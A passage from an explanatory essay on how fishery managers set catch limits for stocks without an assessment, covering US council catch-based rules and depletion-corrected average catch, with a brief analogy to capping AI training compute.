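# Catch limits for fisheries without a stock assessment, and default rules for caps on AI training compute

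## What a catch limit needs, and what is missing without a stock assessment

A catch limit is the largest weight of fish that people may take from a stock in a set period, usually a year. A stock is a population of one species, in one stretch of sea, that managers treat as a unit. The US federal definition of catch, given in the Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Excerpt of Section 600.310(f) from the National Standard 1 Guidelines* (2019), covers commercial, recreational, subsistence and tribal fishing, as well as fish that die after being thrown back.

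Managers normally derive the catch limit from a stock assessment, a population model fitted to data to estimate how many fish there are and how hard boats are fishing them. The data may include landings, scientific surveys and biological studies, according to *Fishery Stock Status Updates*, a page kept by NOAA Fisheries, the US federal fisheries agency. Many stocks have no assessment, but some of them must still have a limit. US law, for example, requires one for most federally managed stocks. When no accepted estimate exists, managers set the limit using a default rule fixed in advance.

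Anyone who would cap training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train an AI model, faces a similar gap. Regulators can count training compute much as port inspectors can weigh a catch. But how much capability a given amount of compute produces depends on algorithms that keep improving, and people can only estimate the gain from those improvements, as they can only estimate the size of a fish stock.

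### How a stock grows

Without fishing, a stock's total weight fluctuates around the level that its food and space can support, called its unfished biomass, B0. At B0, growth and new young only make up for the fish that die of age, disease and predators. The yearly rate of those deaths is natural mortality, M. When fishing thins the stock, the survivors have more to eat and more of their young live, so the stock adds more weight in a year than it loses to natural causes. Boats can take that surplus every year without shrinking the stock.

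Manuel Barange of the UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) compared the surplus to interest on a bank deposit, and overfishing to withdrawing more than the interest (UN News, 2025). The comparison is only partly right, because interest always rises with the deposit, whereas the surplus of a fish stock is zero when the stock is at its maximum size or gone, and largest somewhere in between.

The simplest model of this is

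surplus = r × B × (1 − B/B0)

where B is current biomass and r is the yearly growth rate of a very small stock. Take an invented stock with a B0 of 100,000 tonnes and an r of 0.4. At 90,000 tonnes it yields a surplus of 3,600 tonnes a year, at 50,000 tonnes a surplus of 10,000, and at 10,000 tonnes it is back to 3,600. The peak, 10,000 tonnes, is the maximum sustainable yield (MSY), the largest average catch that the stock can support indefinitely. The biomass that produces it, 50,000 tonnes, is BMSY. The fishing rate that produces it is FMSY, here 10,000 out of 50,000, or 0.2 a year. (Assessment models usually express fishing as a continuous rate, which at values this low comes close to the yearly fraction.)

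Depletion is current biomass divided by B0. The term is confusing at first because a low value means a heavily reduced stock. If our invented stock is down to 30,000 tonnes, its depletion is 0.3.

Real species differ widely in these quantities. Carruthers, Punt and colleagues (2014), in *Evaluating methods for setting catch limits in data-limited fisheries*, simulated stocks with six kinds of life history. Average BMSY ranged from 33% of B0 for sole to 52% for butterfish, and average FMSY from 0.05 for sole to 0.6 for butterfish. Where nobody has measured FMSY, scientists often guess it from M, which is easier to learn from the biology of the fish. An early proposal set FMSY equal to M, and later authors preferred 0.8 or 0.5 times M. These are rough guides, since the true ratio of FMSY to M in the simulated stocks averaged 0.27 for rockfish and 1.4 for snapper. A manager who used half of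 M for the rockfish would fish at nearly twice FMSY.

In NOAA Fisheries' *Status of Stocks 2024*, overfishing means that the harvest rate is above the one that produces MSY, while overfished means that the population is too small. A stock can be overfished even if boats now fish it lightly. The threshold for "too small" is partly a convention. FAO sets it at 0.8 of BMSY (Sharma 2025, *Review of the State of World Marine Fishery Resources*), while US managers often set it at half of BMSY (Carruthers and colleagues). Our invented stock, at 0.6 of BMSY, is overfished by FAO's threshold but not by the usual American one.

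### From biomass to a limit

US managers of an assessed stock set the annual limit in three steps. They start with the overfishing limit (OFL), the catch from fishing the current stock at FMSY. The Gulf Council's *Acceptable Biological Catch control rule* (2011), which applies to federal fisheries in the Gulf of Mexico, calculates it by applying FMSY, or a stand-in for it, to estimated biomass. For the invented stock, the OFL is 0.2 × 30,000 tonnes, or 6,000 tonnes.

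The catch limit has to follow the biomass, because catching the MSY of 10,000 tonnes is not safe when the stock is below BMSY. At 30,000 tonnes, the stock produces a surplus of 8,400 tonnes. A catch of 6,000 tonnes leaves 2,400 tonnes of that surplus in the water and raises next year's OFL to 6,480 tonnes. A catch of 10,000 tonnes shrinks the stock by 1,600 tonnes in the first year, which lowers the next surplus and makes the next loss larger. Under the simple model, if the catch stays at 10,000 tonnes a year, the fish run out in the ninth year.

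The 30,000 tonnes is an estimate. If the true figure is 20,000, the real OFL is 4,000 and a catch of 6,000 is overfishing. Scientists therefore recommend an acceptable biological catch (ABC), which is the OFL minus a buffer for scientific uncertainty. Some buffers are flat fractions. One default in the Gulf Council's *Inventory of ABC Control Rule Tier Systems* (2019) derives the ABC from 75% of FMSY, which gives 4,500 tonnes for the invented stock. If the assessment supplies a probability distribution for the OFL, managers can instead choose the chance of overfishing they will accept, written P*, and set the ABC at the matching catch. Federal guidelines cap that chance at 50%.

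In *Setting Annual Catch Limits for U.S. Fisheries*, an expert report written as the US government prepared its rules, Rosenberg, Agnew and colleagues (2007) argued that the buffer should grow with uncertainty and with the vulnerability of the stock, for example where fish breed slowly. They warned against using a best guess with no buffer for a poorly known stock and adding a buffer only once someone has calculated the uncertainty, because the fleet would then lose catch when knowledge improved. If the buffer instead shrinks as knowledge improves, fishers benefit from supporting data collection. They also cautioned that a stock with plenty of data may still be poorly understood, since assessments often look more precise than later data show them to be.

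Finally, managers set the annual catch limit at or below the ABC, after weighing social, economic and ecological factors and how well they can control the boats. If the fleet in our example tends to catch more than allowed, they might set the limit at 4,200 tonnes.

### Taking the biomass estimate away

Now suppose that nobody knows the biomass is 30,000. The OFL is 0.2 times the biomass, so it cannot be calculated, even if FMSY is known exactly. The ABC is 75% of the OFL, so it is unknown too, and the annual limit has no known ceiling. US councils have an official category for this situation. According to the Gulf Council's inventory, the lowest tier of the Mid-Atlantic council's system is for stocks whose OFL "cannot be specified given the available information".

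A stock that has supplied 8,000 tonnes a year for a long time may still be overfished, so a catch record can't replace an estimate of the stock's size. The invented stock has a surplus of 8,000 tonnes a year at two different sizes, about 72,400 tonnes and about 27,600 tonnes, and the landings are identical at both. At the larger size, the OFL is roughly 14,500 tonnes and the fleet could safely take more. At the smaller size, the OFL is roughly 5,500 tonnes, so the fleet is overfishing, and one bad year would start a decline. Real catch records are harder to interpret, because this comparison assumes that B0 and r are known and that the stock is steady.

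Real catch records are harder to interpret, because part of the catch usually came from running the stock down. Rosenberg and colleagues' main objection to basing limits on average past catch was that it is hard to tell how much of that catch was sustainable. They listed sharks, some rockfish on the US west coast and Pacific ocean perch in Alaska as cases in which quotas set at the historical average had disastrous results. The averages reflected overfishing, and the stocks were depleted before managers could respond.

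### How many stocks lack an assessment

Stocks without an assessment are common. The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), which advises on fisheries in the northeast Atlantic, covers more than 250 stocks of fish and shellfish. It classes more than 60% of them as data-limited, meaning that they lack full analytical assessments, reference points (such as BMSY and FMSY) or short-term forecasts. Carruthers and colleagues, citing work from 2012, put the share of stocks that are assessed at 10 to 50% in developed countries and 5 to 20% in developing ones. An FAO working group also found that most stocks are not assessed, often for lack of data and resources.

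Newer figures don't measure quite the same thing. At the end of 2024, NOAA Fisheries managed 522 stocks and groups of stocks, and knew for 263 of them whether they were overfished. That is about half, the top of the older range, even though the country completed 180 assessments in the 2024 fiscal year. The agency knew for 372 whether overfishing was occurring. This number is higher because the agency can determine this without an assessment, by comparing the catch with an overfishing limit.

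FAO's 2025 global review sorts 2,570 stocks into three tiers by the information used to judge each one. The top tier holds stocks with a formal assessment that experts consider reliable. For the middle tier, FAO fits a simpler production model to catches and supporting data, and for the bottom tier, experts weigh whatever evidence there is. Sharma's slides appear to place 59% of the stocks in the top tier. The difference between this share and the much lower older figures probably doesn't reflect a large improvement, because having a formal assessment was one of the grounds for including a stock in the list (FAO 2024). A list built that way will overstate how much of the world's fish anyone has assessed.

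The gap is smaller when measured by weight of catch. Wyke (2025), writing for the Marine Stewardship Council, which certifies fisheries, reports that the stocks in the review accounted for 74.2% of marine landings in 2021. The earlier list covered 72%, so a fivefold increase in the number of stocks added about two percentage points. This suggests that big fisheries tend to get attention first and that most of the additions were small. American figures are consistent with this, since NOAA Fisheries knows the overfished status of 89% of the stocks that fishers target most. Some regions still have large gaps, though. Sharma puts the unassessed share of landings at 32.4% in the eastern Indian Ocean and 36.5% in the northwest Pacific.

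### The kinds of default rule

Default rules differ in the information they use. Carruthers and colleagues distinguished rules that use recent catches, rules that adjust past catches using an assumption about depletion, and rules that need an estimate of current abundance. Abundance estimates here include indices, which are measures, such as survey catch per hour, that rise and fall with the stock but do not give its absolute size. A few fisheries lack even a catch record, and for these Rosenberg and colleagues recommended keeping the catch as low as possible until catch data are available.

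The other difference is that a static rule sets a limit that does not respond to later changes in the stock, while a feedback rule adjusts the limit when a new observation of the stock comes in.

| What the rule uses | Static version | Feedback version |
|---|---|---|
| Past catch | The median catch of the last 3 or 10 years, or the third-highest of the last 10 | Average catch, halved if biomass is below 20% of B0 and doubled if it is above 65%, with regular re-estimates |
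| Assumed depletion | Past catch corrected on the assumption that the stock stands at 40% of B0 | The same correction, with a fresh depletion estimate each time |
| Index or biomass estimate | None, unless managers never repeat the survey | The last limit moved up or down with a survey index, or a guess at FMSY (say 0.5 of M) times current biomass |
| No usable data | No fishing, or the lowest practical catch, until evidence arrives | None |

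Some entries, such as the median catch of the last three years, do not fit neatly. That median changes only when catches change, and under a binding limit catches largely reflect the limit. An early mistake can therefore distort the catch record that managers use to calculate the next limit. Carruthers and colleagues noted that rules based on current biomass avoid this problem, because one year's prescribed catch does not directly enter the next calculation.

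Feedback from a survey can help managers stop a decline even when they don't know the absolute size of the stock. Suppose the invented stock stands at 27,600 tonnes under a fixed limit of 8,000, and a poor year reduces it to 25,000. The surplus drops to 7,500 tonnes, which is below the limit, so the stock shrinks a little faster every year. A survey would show a fall of about 9%. If managers cut the limit by the same 9%, to roughly 7,250 tonnes, the catch is again below the surplus and the decline stops. This assumes an accurate survey. Real surveys are noisy, and a rule that follows a noisy index will sometimes cut the catch of a healthy stock or raise the catch of a failing one.

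## US federal fisheries: a fixed fraction of past catch

The Magnuson-Stevens Act has governed fishing in US federal waters since 1976, but it did not require yearly catch limits for most stocks until Congress amended it in 2006. The amendment told the regional councils, which write the management plans, to set limits "at a level such that overfishing does not occur in the fishery". Rosenberg and colleagues report that the deadline was 2010 for fisheries already experiencing overfishing and 2011 for all others. They advised including minor and poorly known stocks too, unless fishing very clearly could not affect them significantly.

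The National Marine Fisheries Service (NOAA Fisheries) published guidelines for the new duty in January 2009. Its *Question and Answers Related To Annual Catch Limits and National Standard 1* explains how they apply to stocks without data, which the Act does not exempt. A council must set a limit even if its scientific advisers do not recommend an ABC. It must also set one if it has no landings data, in which case it should start collecting some. The agency reasoned that if nobody can calculate the scientific uncertainty, that is itself evidence of high uncertainty, so the rule should be correspondingly conservative. It gave recent average catch as an example of a possible basis for the rule.

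Not every stock needs its own annual limit. Species that live for about a year are exempt unless they are subject to overfishing, and stocks under an international agreement may be exempt. If boats don't target a species, generally don't keep it, and are unlikely to overfish it, councils can class it as an "ecosystem component", which takes it out of the managed fishery. They can also group a poorly known stock with an assessed one and manage the group based on the assessed stock. Rosenberg and colleagues distrusted grouping because a limit that suits the group can severely deplete its most vulnerable member. They gave the example of hammerheads in a group of sharks.

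### The 1998 formula

The idea of basing catch limits on average catch predates 2009. Restrepo, Thompson and colleagues (1998) set out a version for the fisheries service in *Technical Guidance On the Use of Precautionary Approaches to Implementing National Standard*. National Standard 1 is the Act's instruction to prevent overfishing while achieving the best continuing yield. For a stock with no reliable estimates of biomass or MSY, they proposed taking the average catch from a period with no sign of declining abundance and multiplying it by a factor that depends on how large the stock seems to be.

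| Judged size of the stock | Limit, as a share of average catch | Target, as a share of average catch |
|---|---|---|
| Above BMSY | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Below BMSY but not overfished | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Overfished | 0.33 | 0.25 |

The limit is the catch managers should not exceed, and the target is the catch they should aim for. These roughly correspond to what were later called the OFL and the ABC. Since data-poor stocks have no biomass estimate, managers would probably have to choose the row by "informed judgement", for instance by polling experts.

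The formula works well on the invented stock from the previous section if the experts choose the right row. The stock is at 27,600 tonnes, the smaller of the two sizes that yield a steady 8,000 tonnes a year. This is below BMSY but above the usual American threshold for an overfished stock, so the limit is 0.67 × 8,000, or 5,360 tonnes, close to the true OFL of about 5,500. If the experts wrongly place the stock above BMSY, the limit stays at 8,000 tonnes and overfishing continues.

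The factors have little support. Restrepo and colleagues got the limit factors by dividing the target factors by 0.75, a ratio they took from their rule for better-known stocks, where managers aim for 75% of the FMSY fishing rate. A simple population model supported that rule, since fishing at 75% of FMSY still produced at least 94% of MSY and left the stock 25 to 31% above BMSY. But they noted that this result covers only stocks whose FMSY is reliably known.

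Cutting the fishing rate also works differently from cutting the catch. At 75% of FMSY, the invented stock settles at 62,500 tonnes and yields 9,375 tonnes a year. If the stock shrinks, the catch shrinks with it. A fixed catch of 75% of MSY, or 7,500 tonnes, is lower, and it is safer when the stock is large. But if the stock falls below 25,000 tonnes, 7,500 tonnes is more than the surplus, and the stock declines until someone changes the limit. The 25% margin makes a collapse under a fixed catch less likely, but it doesn't provide the automatic correction that made the original rule attractive.

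### What the councils adopted

The North Pacific council, which manages the groundfish off Alaska, sorts stocks into six tiers by the quality of the information about them. According to the Gulf Council staff's 2019 inventory, the OFL for the lowest tier, Tier 6, is the average catch from 1978 through 1995, unless the North Pacific council's scientists establish another value based on the best available information. The ABC can be at most 75% of the OFL. The six tiers were still in use for the Bering Sea and Aleutian Islands in the harvest limits published in the Federal Register (2025).

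For its least-known stocks, the South Atlantic council used a decision tree. If the catch could rise beyond its usual range without causing concern, the ABC was the third-highest annual catch from 1999 to 2008. If a rise would cause concern, the ABC for species that boats targeted was the median annual catch from the same ten years, and scientists judged species caught mainly by accident case by case. A separate level, for snappers and groupers only, used a score for the risk of overexploitation.

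The Mid-Atlantic council set the OFL for Atlantic mackerel at the median catch of the last three years. Carruthers and colleagues trace both the South Atlantic and the Mid-Atlantic rules to the 1998 proposal, but note that neither council adopted the proposal's downward adjustment. The Western Pacific council adopted it, and its lowest tier multiplies median recent catch by 1.00, 0.67 or 0.33, depending on the state the stock is judged to be in.

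The Gulf of Mexico council wrote two rules. Tier 3a is for stocks that experts consider fairly safe, for example because landings have no trend or are small relative to the stock. The OFL is the mean of recent landings plus two standard deviations (a measure of how widely the yearly figures vary), and the default ABC is the mean plus one standard deviation. Tier 3b is for stocks whose recent landings may be unsustainable. For these, the OFL is the mean and the default ABC is 75% of it, although the council can choose anything from 65% to 100%. The council recommends using at least ten years of landings for either calculation.

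### The same catches under each rule

Suppose a small fishery landed these amounts over ten years, in tonnes: 620, 700, 900, 1,000, 860, 740, 600, 500, 420 and 460. The mean is 680 and the standard deviation is 196. The table uses all ten years as the reference period for every rule except the mackerel rule.

| Rule | Calculation of the ABC | ABC (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| North Pacific, Tier 6 | 75% of the mean, at most | 510 |
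| South Atlantic, more catch judged harmless | Third-highest year | 860 |
| South Atlantic, targeted stock | Median | 660 |
| Mid-Atlantic mackerel | Median of the last three years | 460 |
| Gulf, Tier 3a | Mean plus one standard deviation | 876 |
| Gulf, Tier 3b | 75% of the mean | 510 |
| Western Pacific, stock above BMSY | Median | 660 |
| Western Pacific, below BMSY but not overfished | 67% of the median | 442 |
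| Western Pacific, overfished | 33% of the median | 218 |

The highest figure is four times the lowest. Part of that spread is deliberate, because the Gulf and Western Pacific rules produce different figures for stocks in different condition. But the South Atlantic and Mid-Atlantic medians differ by 200 tonnes only because one covers ten years and the other covers three.

The mean depends just as much on the choice of years. It is 816 tonnes over the first five years and 544 over the last five, so a council that chooses the early years gets a limit 50% higher from the same formula. Tier 6 fixes the years in advance, which at least prevents people from arguing for whichever ones suit them.

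Because Tier 3a adds the standard deviation of past landings to their mean, a more erratic catch record produces a higher limit. If the landings had varied twice as much around the same mean, the ABC would be 1,072 tonnes instead of 876. The council gives the default a 16% risk of exceeding the OFL. This is the chance that a normally distributed catch, centred on the ABC and with the same standard deviation as past landings, would exceed the past mean plus two standard deviations. The calculation uses only catch data, so the risk would still come out at 16% if the OFL were ten times too high for the stock.

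The Caribbean council was considering a rule that could allow a much higher catch. Under its 2019 draft, scientists would take the 75th percentile of past landings for a stock with low vulnerability to fishing, multiply it by a number below 3, and then apply a buffer. The 75th percentile here is about 830 tonnes, so the ABC could reach roughly 2,200 tonnes, more than double the highest annual landings on record. The multiplier was meant to depend on the stock's biology and on how heavily people thought it was already fished.

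### What the catches leave open

All these calculations rely on the catch record, which can be a weak guide to how much catch a stock can sustain. In the simple population model from the previous section, two stocks of very different sizes can supply exactly the landings listed above. Both have a growth rate of 0.4 and therefore an FMSY of 0.2. One has an unfished biomass of 5,000 tonnes and starts the ten years at 4,000 tonnes, while the other has an unfished biomass of 50,000 tonnes and starts at 45,000 tonnes.

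The two stocks have identical landings, but their OFLs differ by a factor of about 30. The small stock ends the decade at about 1,580 tonnes, with an OFL of about 317 tonnes. The large stock grows slightly, to about 48,600 tonnes, and its OFL is about 9,700 tonnes. Catches from the small stock fell after the fourth year while the fish were running out. Fish in the large stock were plentiful throughout, so catches must have fallen for another reason, perhaps a lower price or boats leaving for a better fishery.

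For the large stock, every limit in the table is far too strict, though that matters little if nobody wants the extra fish. For the small stock, every limit except the lowest allows overfishing. A catch of 860 tonnes a year, the third-highest in the record, would wipe it out in the fourth year. Even the Western Pacific rule allows overfishing if the experts correctly judge the stock to be below BMSY but not overfished, because the limit is then 442 tonnes. The 0.67 factor came close to the right answer for the 8,000-tonne fishery because that catch was steady. Here the average includes fish that the fleet took by shrinking the stock.

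Because Restrepo and colleagues anticipated this, they wanted a reference period in which abundance was not declining. The small stock declined in nine of the ten years, so their condition would rule out almost the whole record. But managers need some evidence about abundance to apply the condition. Without a survey, they may have no evidence of decline, and a stock in steep decline then passes the test as easily as a healthy one.

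#### The ratchet

A rolling reference period adds a further problem because boats often catch somewhat less than the limit, due to bad weather, weak demand or an early closure. If managers calculate next year's limit from those catches, the limit falls, and the next year's catch has to stay under it.

Suppose the fleet in the example catches 90% of its limit every year, and managers reset the limit each year to the median of the last three catches. The limit falls from 460 tonnes in year 11 to 378 in year 14 and 276 in year 20, a 40% cut that has nothing to do with the number of fish. If the fleet instead exceeded its limit by 10% every year, the limit would rise, unless managers penalised the overruns.

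Fixed years, such as the North Pacific's 1978 to 1995, avoid the ratchet, but the limit then stays the same whatever happens to the stock. The Gulf rules partly address this by requiring a review of the stock's tier when the trend in landings changes over three consecutive years. However, the stock could still decline without triggering a review for as long as boats can fill their quota.

The National Marine Fisheries Service gave councils another way to deal with the ratchet. If the recent average catch is an appropriate target, they may set the limit somewhat above it, so that catches can vary from year to year and still average the old level. This is sensible where the average is sustainable, and the agency required that the best available information support that finding. It is hard to see what that information would be for a stock known only from its landings.

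### The case for the councils

The councils' best defence is that they had little choice. Congress required a limit for nearly every stock by a fixed date, and for many stocks landings were the only usable data. The agency's guidance allowed councils to base limits on average catch. Restrepo and colleagues had also conceded that there are few ways to set meaningful limits in such cases, and that the priority should be to collect better data.

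Even an inaccurate limit based on past catch can also be useful, because it stops a fishery from expanding quickly on a stock that nobody has studied. If the fleet has been taking a small share of a large stock, holding the catch near its past level is safe, and managers can raise the limit later if evidence supports it. The Gulf's Tier 3a makes the most sense in this situation.

This defence justifies using catch data better than it justifies the particular rules. The law required a number that prevents overfishing, and a median with no reduction leaves no margin for the chance that past catches were too high. The 1998 formula was available and needed no extra time series, only a judgement about the stock. That judgement could be wrong, but leaving it out gives the same limit as assuming that the stock is above BMSY, the most optimistic of the three possibilities. The simulations by Carruthers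 and colleagues also count against the simple rules, because for most types of fish, methods using only past catches often did worse than keeping fishing at its current level.

### How many such limits remain

A current national count is hard to find. Carruthers and colleagues wrote in 2014 that the councils for the Southeast and the Mid-Atlantic applied catch-based methods to "dozens of stocks". Federal status figures for the end of 2024 imply that at least 109 stocks had a determination on overfishing but none on biomass. Some of those overfishing determinations probably depend on a catch-based OFL, but others will rest on better methods, so 109 is not an estimate of the number of catch-based limits.

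The number can also fall without anyone learning more about the fish. In 2018 the Western Pacific council moved to reclassify hundreds of fisheries as ecosystem component species to free limited resources for priority fisheries, according to Samoa News' *WestPac Fishery Council demands inclusion of cultural value in federal prioritization framework* (2026). Species in that category don't need an annual catch limit.

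The duty to set annual limits was still in place in 2026. A February rule in the Federal Register (2026) relied on the National Standard guidelines as current, and a March notice in the Federal Register restated that the Bering Sea plan requires an OFL, an ABC and a total allowable catch every year for each target species. The rules may be loosened. ECO Magazine's *NOAA Fisheries Outlines Science-Based Reforms to Boost American Seafood Production* (2026) reports that the fisheries agency issued guidance on regional priorities in July 2026 and, on 2 September, announced a list of regulatory reforms to support a presidential order on seafood competitiveness. In NOAA Fisheries' *Advancing Agency-Level Reforms to Restore American Seafood Competitiveness* (2026), agency head Eugenio Piñeiro Soler wrote that fishermen need the government to clear bureaucratic barriers. The agency can revise its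 guidelines, but only Congress can remove the requirement for annual limits.

Funding may matter more than the guidelines. Samoa News reported in March 2026 that the agency planned to cut funding to its regions and science centres and to focus on fewer of its more than 500 stocks, ranking them mainly by monetary value. The Western Pacific council objected that such a ranking misses the importance of its small bottomfish and crab fisheries for food and culture. A stock that stays in a management plan but loses its survey still needs a limit every year, so the cuts would probably lead to more stocks being managed by rules based on past catch.

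## Widow rockfish and redfish: average catch corrected for depletion

When fishing shrinks a stock, part of the catch is a one-off gain from that decline. *Depletion-corrected average catch* (MacCall 2009) estimates this part and removes it from the average. The formula (DCAC) needs the catch record, natural mortality M, the ratio of FMSY to M, and the amount by which the stock has fallen.

### From potential yield to a corrected average

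An old rule of thumb for unassessed stocks put BMSY at half of B0 and FMSY at M, which gives a yearly yield of 0.5MB0. By 2009 both assumptions looked too high. MacCall lowered BMSY to 0.4 of B0 and set FMSY at c times M, where c is usually 1 or less. Fishing a stock of size BMSY at the rate FMSY then gives

potential yield = cM × 0.4B0 = 0.4cMB0

This is no use as a catch limit if nobody knows B0, but it can measure the one-off catch, which MacCall called the windfall. If biomass falls by a fraction D of B0, the fleet has taken D × B0 tonnes more than the stock produced. Dividing by the potential yield turns those tonnes into years of sustainable yield:

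W = DB0 / (0.4cMB0) = D / (0.4cM)

B0 cancels. Suppose that B0 is 100,000 tonnes, M is 0.1 and c is 1, and that boats fish the stock down to 40,000 tonnes. The potential yield is 4,000 tonnes a year and the windfall is 60,000 tonnes, or 15 years' worth. If B0 were 200,000 tonnes, both figures would double and the windfall would still be 15 years' worth. (D measures a fall, so it runs the opposite way to depletion. A stock that starts unfished and ends at a depletion of 0.4 has a D of 0.6.)

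The last step treats the total catch over n years as n years of sustainable yield plus another W years' worth from the windfall:

sustainable yield = total catch / (n + W)

If biomass has not changed, W is zero and the result is the plain average. If the stock has grown, W is negative and the result is above the average.

The formula assumes that a stock produces the same amount every year, whatever its size. Real stocks produce little surplus near B0, so the assumption is wrong for the early years of a new fishery. For a stock that has declined, the error makes the result cautious. The total catch equals what the stock produced plus the windfall, so the result is a weighted average of actual yearly production and potential yield. If the inputs are right, neither should exceed MSY for long, so the result shouldn't either.

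### Widow rockfish, 1988

Boats began fishing widow rockfish heavily off the US west coast in about 1981. They had barely fished the stock before, and they faced almost no restrictions for the first three years. By the end of 1988 they had landed 127,000 tonnes, an average of 15,900 tonnes a year. That year's stock assessment estimated that biomass was at or above BMSY. MacCall used the values a scientist would have chosen at the time for M (0.15), D (0.5) and c (1).

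W = 0.5 / (0.4 × 1 × 0.15) = 8.33

sustainable yield = 127,000 / (8 + 8.33) = 7,776 tonnes

On these inputs, slightly more than half of the fleet's total catch was windfall. The Pacific Fishery Management Council cut the catch below the average, but only to a quota of 12,100 tonnes for 1989.

MacCall advised against relying on a single figure. He drew 10,000 random sets of M, D and c from ranges that reflected their uncertainty, and calculated a yield for each set. The median was 7,308 tonnes, the 95th percentile 11,367 and the 99th percentile 13,013. The quota was between the 95th and 99th percentiles, so by this calculation it had less than a one in twenty chance of being sustainable. The following year's assessment recommended 7,900 tonnes for 1990, but the council adopted 12,400, which was above the 99th percentile, by then 12,055.

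Later events suggest that even 7,776 tonnes was too high. *Depletion-Adjusted Average Catch* (MacCall 2007), which describes an early version of the method, reports that assessments in the mid-1990s put the sustainable yield at around 5,000 tonnes and biomass at 20 to 33% of B0. Managers declared the stock overfished in 2000. Landings in that paper total about 80,000 tonnes from 1989 to 2000. A constant quota of 7,776 tonnes would have allowed 93,000 tonnes over the same period, although it would have allowed less than was landed in the first two years. The council's quotas were too high, but replacing them with the 1988 estimate would probably not have kept the stock healthy.

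Two of the inputs were too optimistic. By 2009, scientists thought M was 0.125, and MacCall considered a c of 0.6 typical of west coast rockfish. These values lower the estimate to about 5,150 tonnes, close to the assessments of the mid-1990s. In the 2007 version he had already chosen a c of 0.5, below the west coast average of 0.62, because an average value is too risky for a catch limit, which is meant to prevent overfishing. Poor survival of young fish in the 1990s may also have contributed to the decline, and no formula that uses only past catches could have predicted it.

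### Redfish, 1934 to 1988

Redfish in the Gulf of Maine and on Georges Bank, off New England, had a much longer history of heavy fishing, and by the 1980s the stock was severely depleted. Boats landed 1,010,230 tonnes in 55 years, an average of 18,368 tonnes a year. With M at 0.05, D at 0.95 and c at 1, W is 47.5 and the corrected average is 1,010,230 / (55 + 47.5), or 9,856 tonnes a year.

A full assessment in 2008 estimated MSY at 8,951 tonnes. Some of its reviewers doubted that MSY could be so low, since the fishery had taken more than twice as much for nearly two decades. The correction could explain those larger catches, because it attributes 46% of the historical catch to depleting the stock. The uncorrected average exceeds 14,112 tonnes, the 99th percentile of MacCall's random draws.

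The agreement with the assessment is encouraging but is not an independent check. MacCall took M from the same assessment, and by 2009 the stock's collapse was well known, so there were good grounds for the value of D. A manager applying the formula in 1950, for example, would have had neither advantage. The estimate also depends on c. With c at 0.6, the value MacCall favoured for west coast rockfish, it falls to about 7,530 tonnes, which is 16% below the assessed MSY instead of 10% above it.

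### Which guess matters most

The table recalculates the 1988 widow rockfish figure with other values of D and M, keeping c at 1. All yields are in tonnes.

| Fall in biomass (D) | M = 0.075 | M = 0.15 | M = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 7,776 | 10,438 | 12,595 |
| 0.50 | 5,149 | 7,776 | 10,438 |
| 0.75 | 3,848 | 6,195 | 8,912 |

Some figures repeat because the formula uses D, c and M only through the ratio of D to cM. Doubling D has the same effect as halving M or halving c, so the input that people know least well matters most.

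Going by MacCall's own error ranges, M affects the widow rockfish yield the most. Moving M one standard deviation either way gives yields from 5,842 to 9,728 tonnes, compared with 6,743 to 9,181 for D and 6,896 to 8,498 for c. But he assumed a fairly narrow range for D because widow rockfish had an assessment. If D were known only to lie between 0.1 and 0.9, the yield could be anywhere from 5,522 to 13,138 tonnes, and D would matter most. For redfish, he treated D as almost certain, so an error of one standard deviation in D changes the result by only about 50 tonnes, while the same error in M changes it by more than 2,000.

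All three inputs matter less when the catch record is long. Correcting for a windfall worth 8.33 years of sustainable catch roughly halves the average from an 8-year record, but lowers the average from a 40-year record by only 17%.

### Where the correction fails

MacCall recommended the method only for species with an M below about 0.2. Fish that die and reproduce quickly can replace lost biomass quickly, so the windfall amounts to only a few years of yield. With an M of 0.6, a c of 1 and a D of 0.5, W is about 2, and over a 40-year record the correction lowers the average by 5%. The method then gives almost the same limit as the plain average and has all the same weaknesses.

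D is a harder problem, because analysts with a good abundance index could fit a conventional production model and might not need DCAC at all. The method is therefore meant for fisheries in which D is hardest to estimate. MacCall suggested asking experts or experienced fishers, and the web page for his software, *Depletion-Corrected Average Catch (DCAC)*, allows an "educated guess". Fishers who know that their answer will be used to set their quota have an incentive to report a small decline. If nobody knows anything about D, MacCall suggested assuming a cautious value such as 0.5.

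The estimated yield is proportional to the recorded catch, so if boats reported only half of what they killed, the estimate is half of what it should be. This does little harm to the stock if they keep reporting half, because the limit and the reported catch are then wrong by the same factor. But if reporting gets worse after managers set the limit, the real catch can exceed the sustainable yield even while the reported catch stays within the limit.

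The method also doesn't suit a stock that is already badly depleted, because it estimates what the stock could have yielded at the sizes typical of the whole period. If the redfish stock began unfished and D was 0.95, it ended at 5% of B0, an eighth of BMSY. In his 2007 version, MacCall suggested scaling the yield down in proportion for stocks below BMSY, which would cut the redfish figure from 9,856 tonnes to about 1,230. The 2009 paper has no such adjustment and says only that DCAC is not directly suitable for setting catches in a rebuilding plan. In simulations by Carruthers and colleagues, only rules that tracked changes in abundance or depletion did well for heavily reduced stocks.

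The two invented stocks from the previous section, which had identical landings over ten years, show how well the correction works when its inputs are right. For the small stock, D is 0.48 and W is about 6, so removing the windfall lowers the average from 680 tonnes to 424. This is a clear improvement, but it is still above the stock's OFL of 317 tonnes and only just below its surplus of about 433. For the large stock, which grew slightly, the formula gives only about 750 tonnes, compared with an OFL of 9,700, because DCAC can't detect yield that the fleet never tried to take.

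### Rebuilding the stock's history

DCAC ignores the order in which catches happened and the effect of biomass on production. Depletion-based stock reduction analysis (DB-SRA) puts both back. Dick and MacCall (2010), in *Determining Yields and Reference Points for Data-Poor Stocks*, described an early version, and the finished method appeared in 2011. It needs a catch figure for every year since fishing began, the age at which the fish mature, and the same kinds of input as DCAC, plus a range for BMSY as a share of B0. The calculation goes as follows:

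1. Draw random values for M, the ratio of FMSY to M, the ratio of BMSY to B0, and depletion in the final year. Together these fix the shape of the stock's production curve, but not its size.
2. Guess a B0 and start the stock there.
3. Move forward year by year, adding production and subtracting the catch. Production depends on biomass some years earlier, because new fish take time to mature.
4. Adjust B0 until the stock ends at the depletion drawn in the first step.
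5. Multiply the final biomass by FMSY to get an OFL.
6. Repeat this thousands of times, discard any run in which the stock goes extinct, and take the median OFL.

Unlike DCAC, the method therefore estimates B0 and current biomass, but these estimates depend heavily on the assumed depletion. The ten-year catch record from the previous section can illustrate this in the simple population model, with a growth rate of 0.4, no maturity delay, and a stock that starts unfished.

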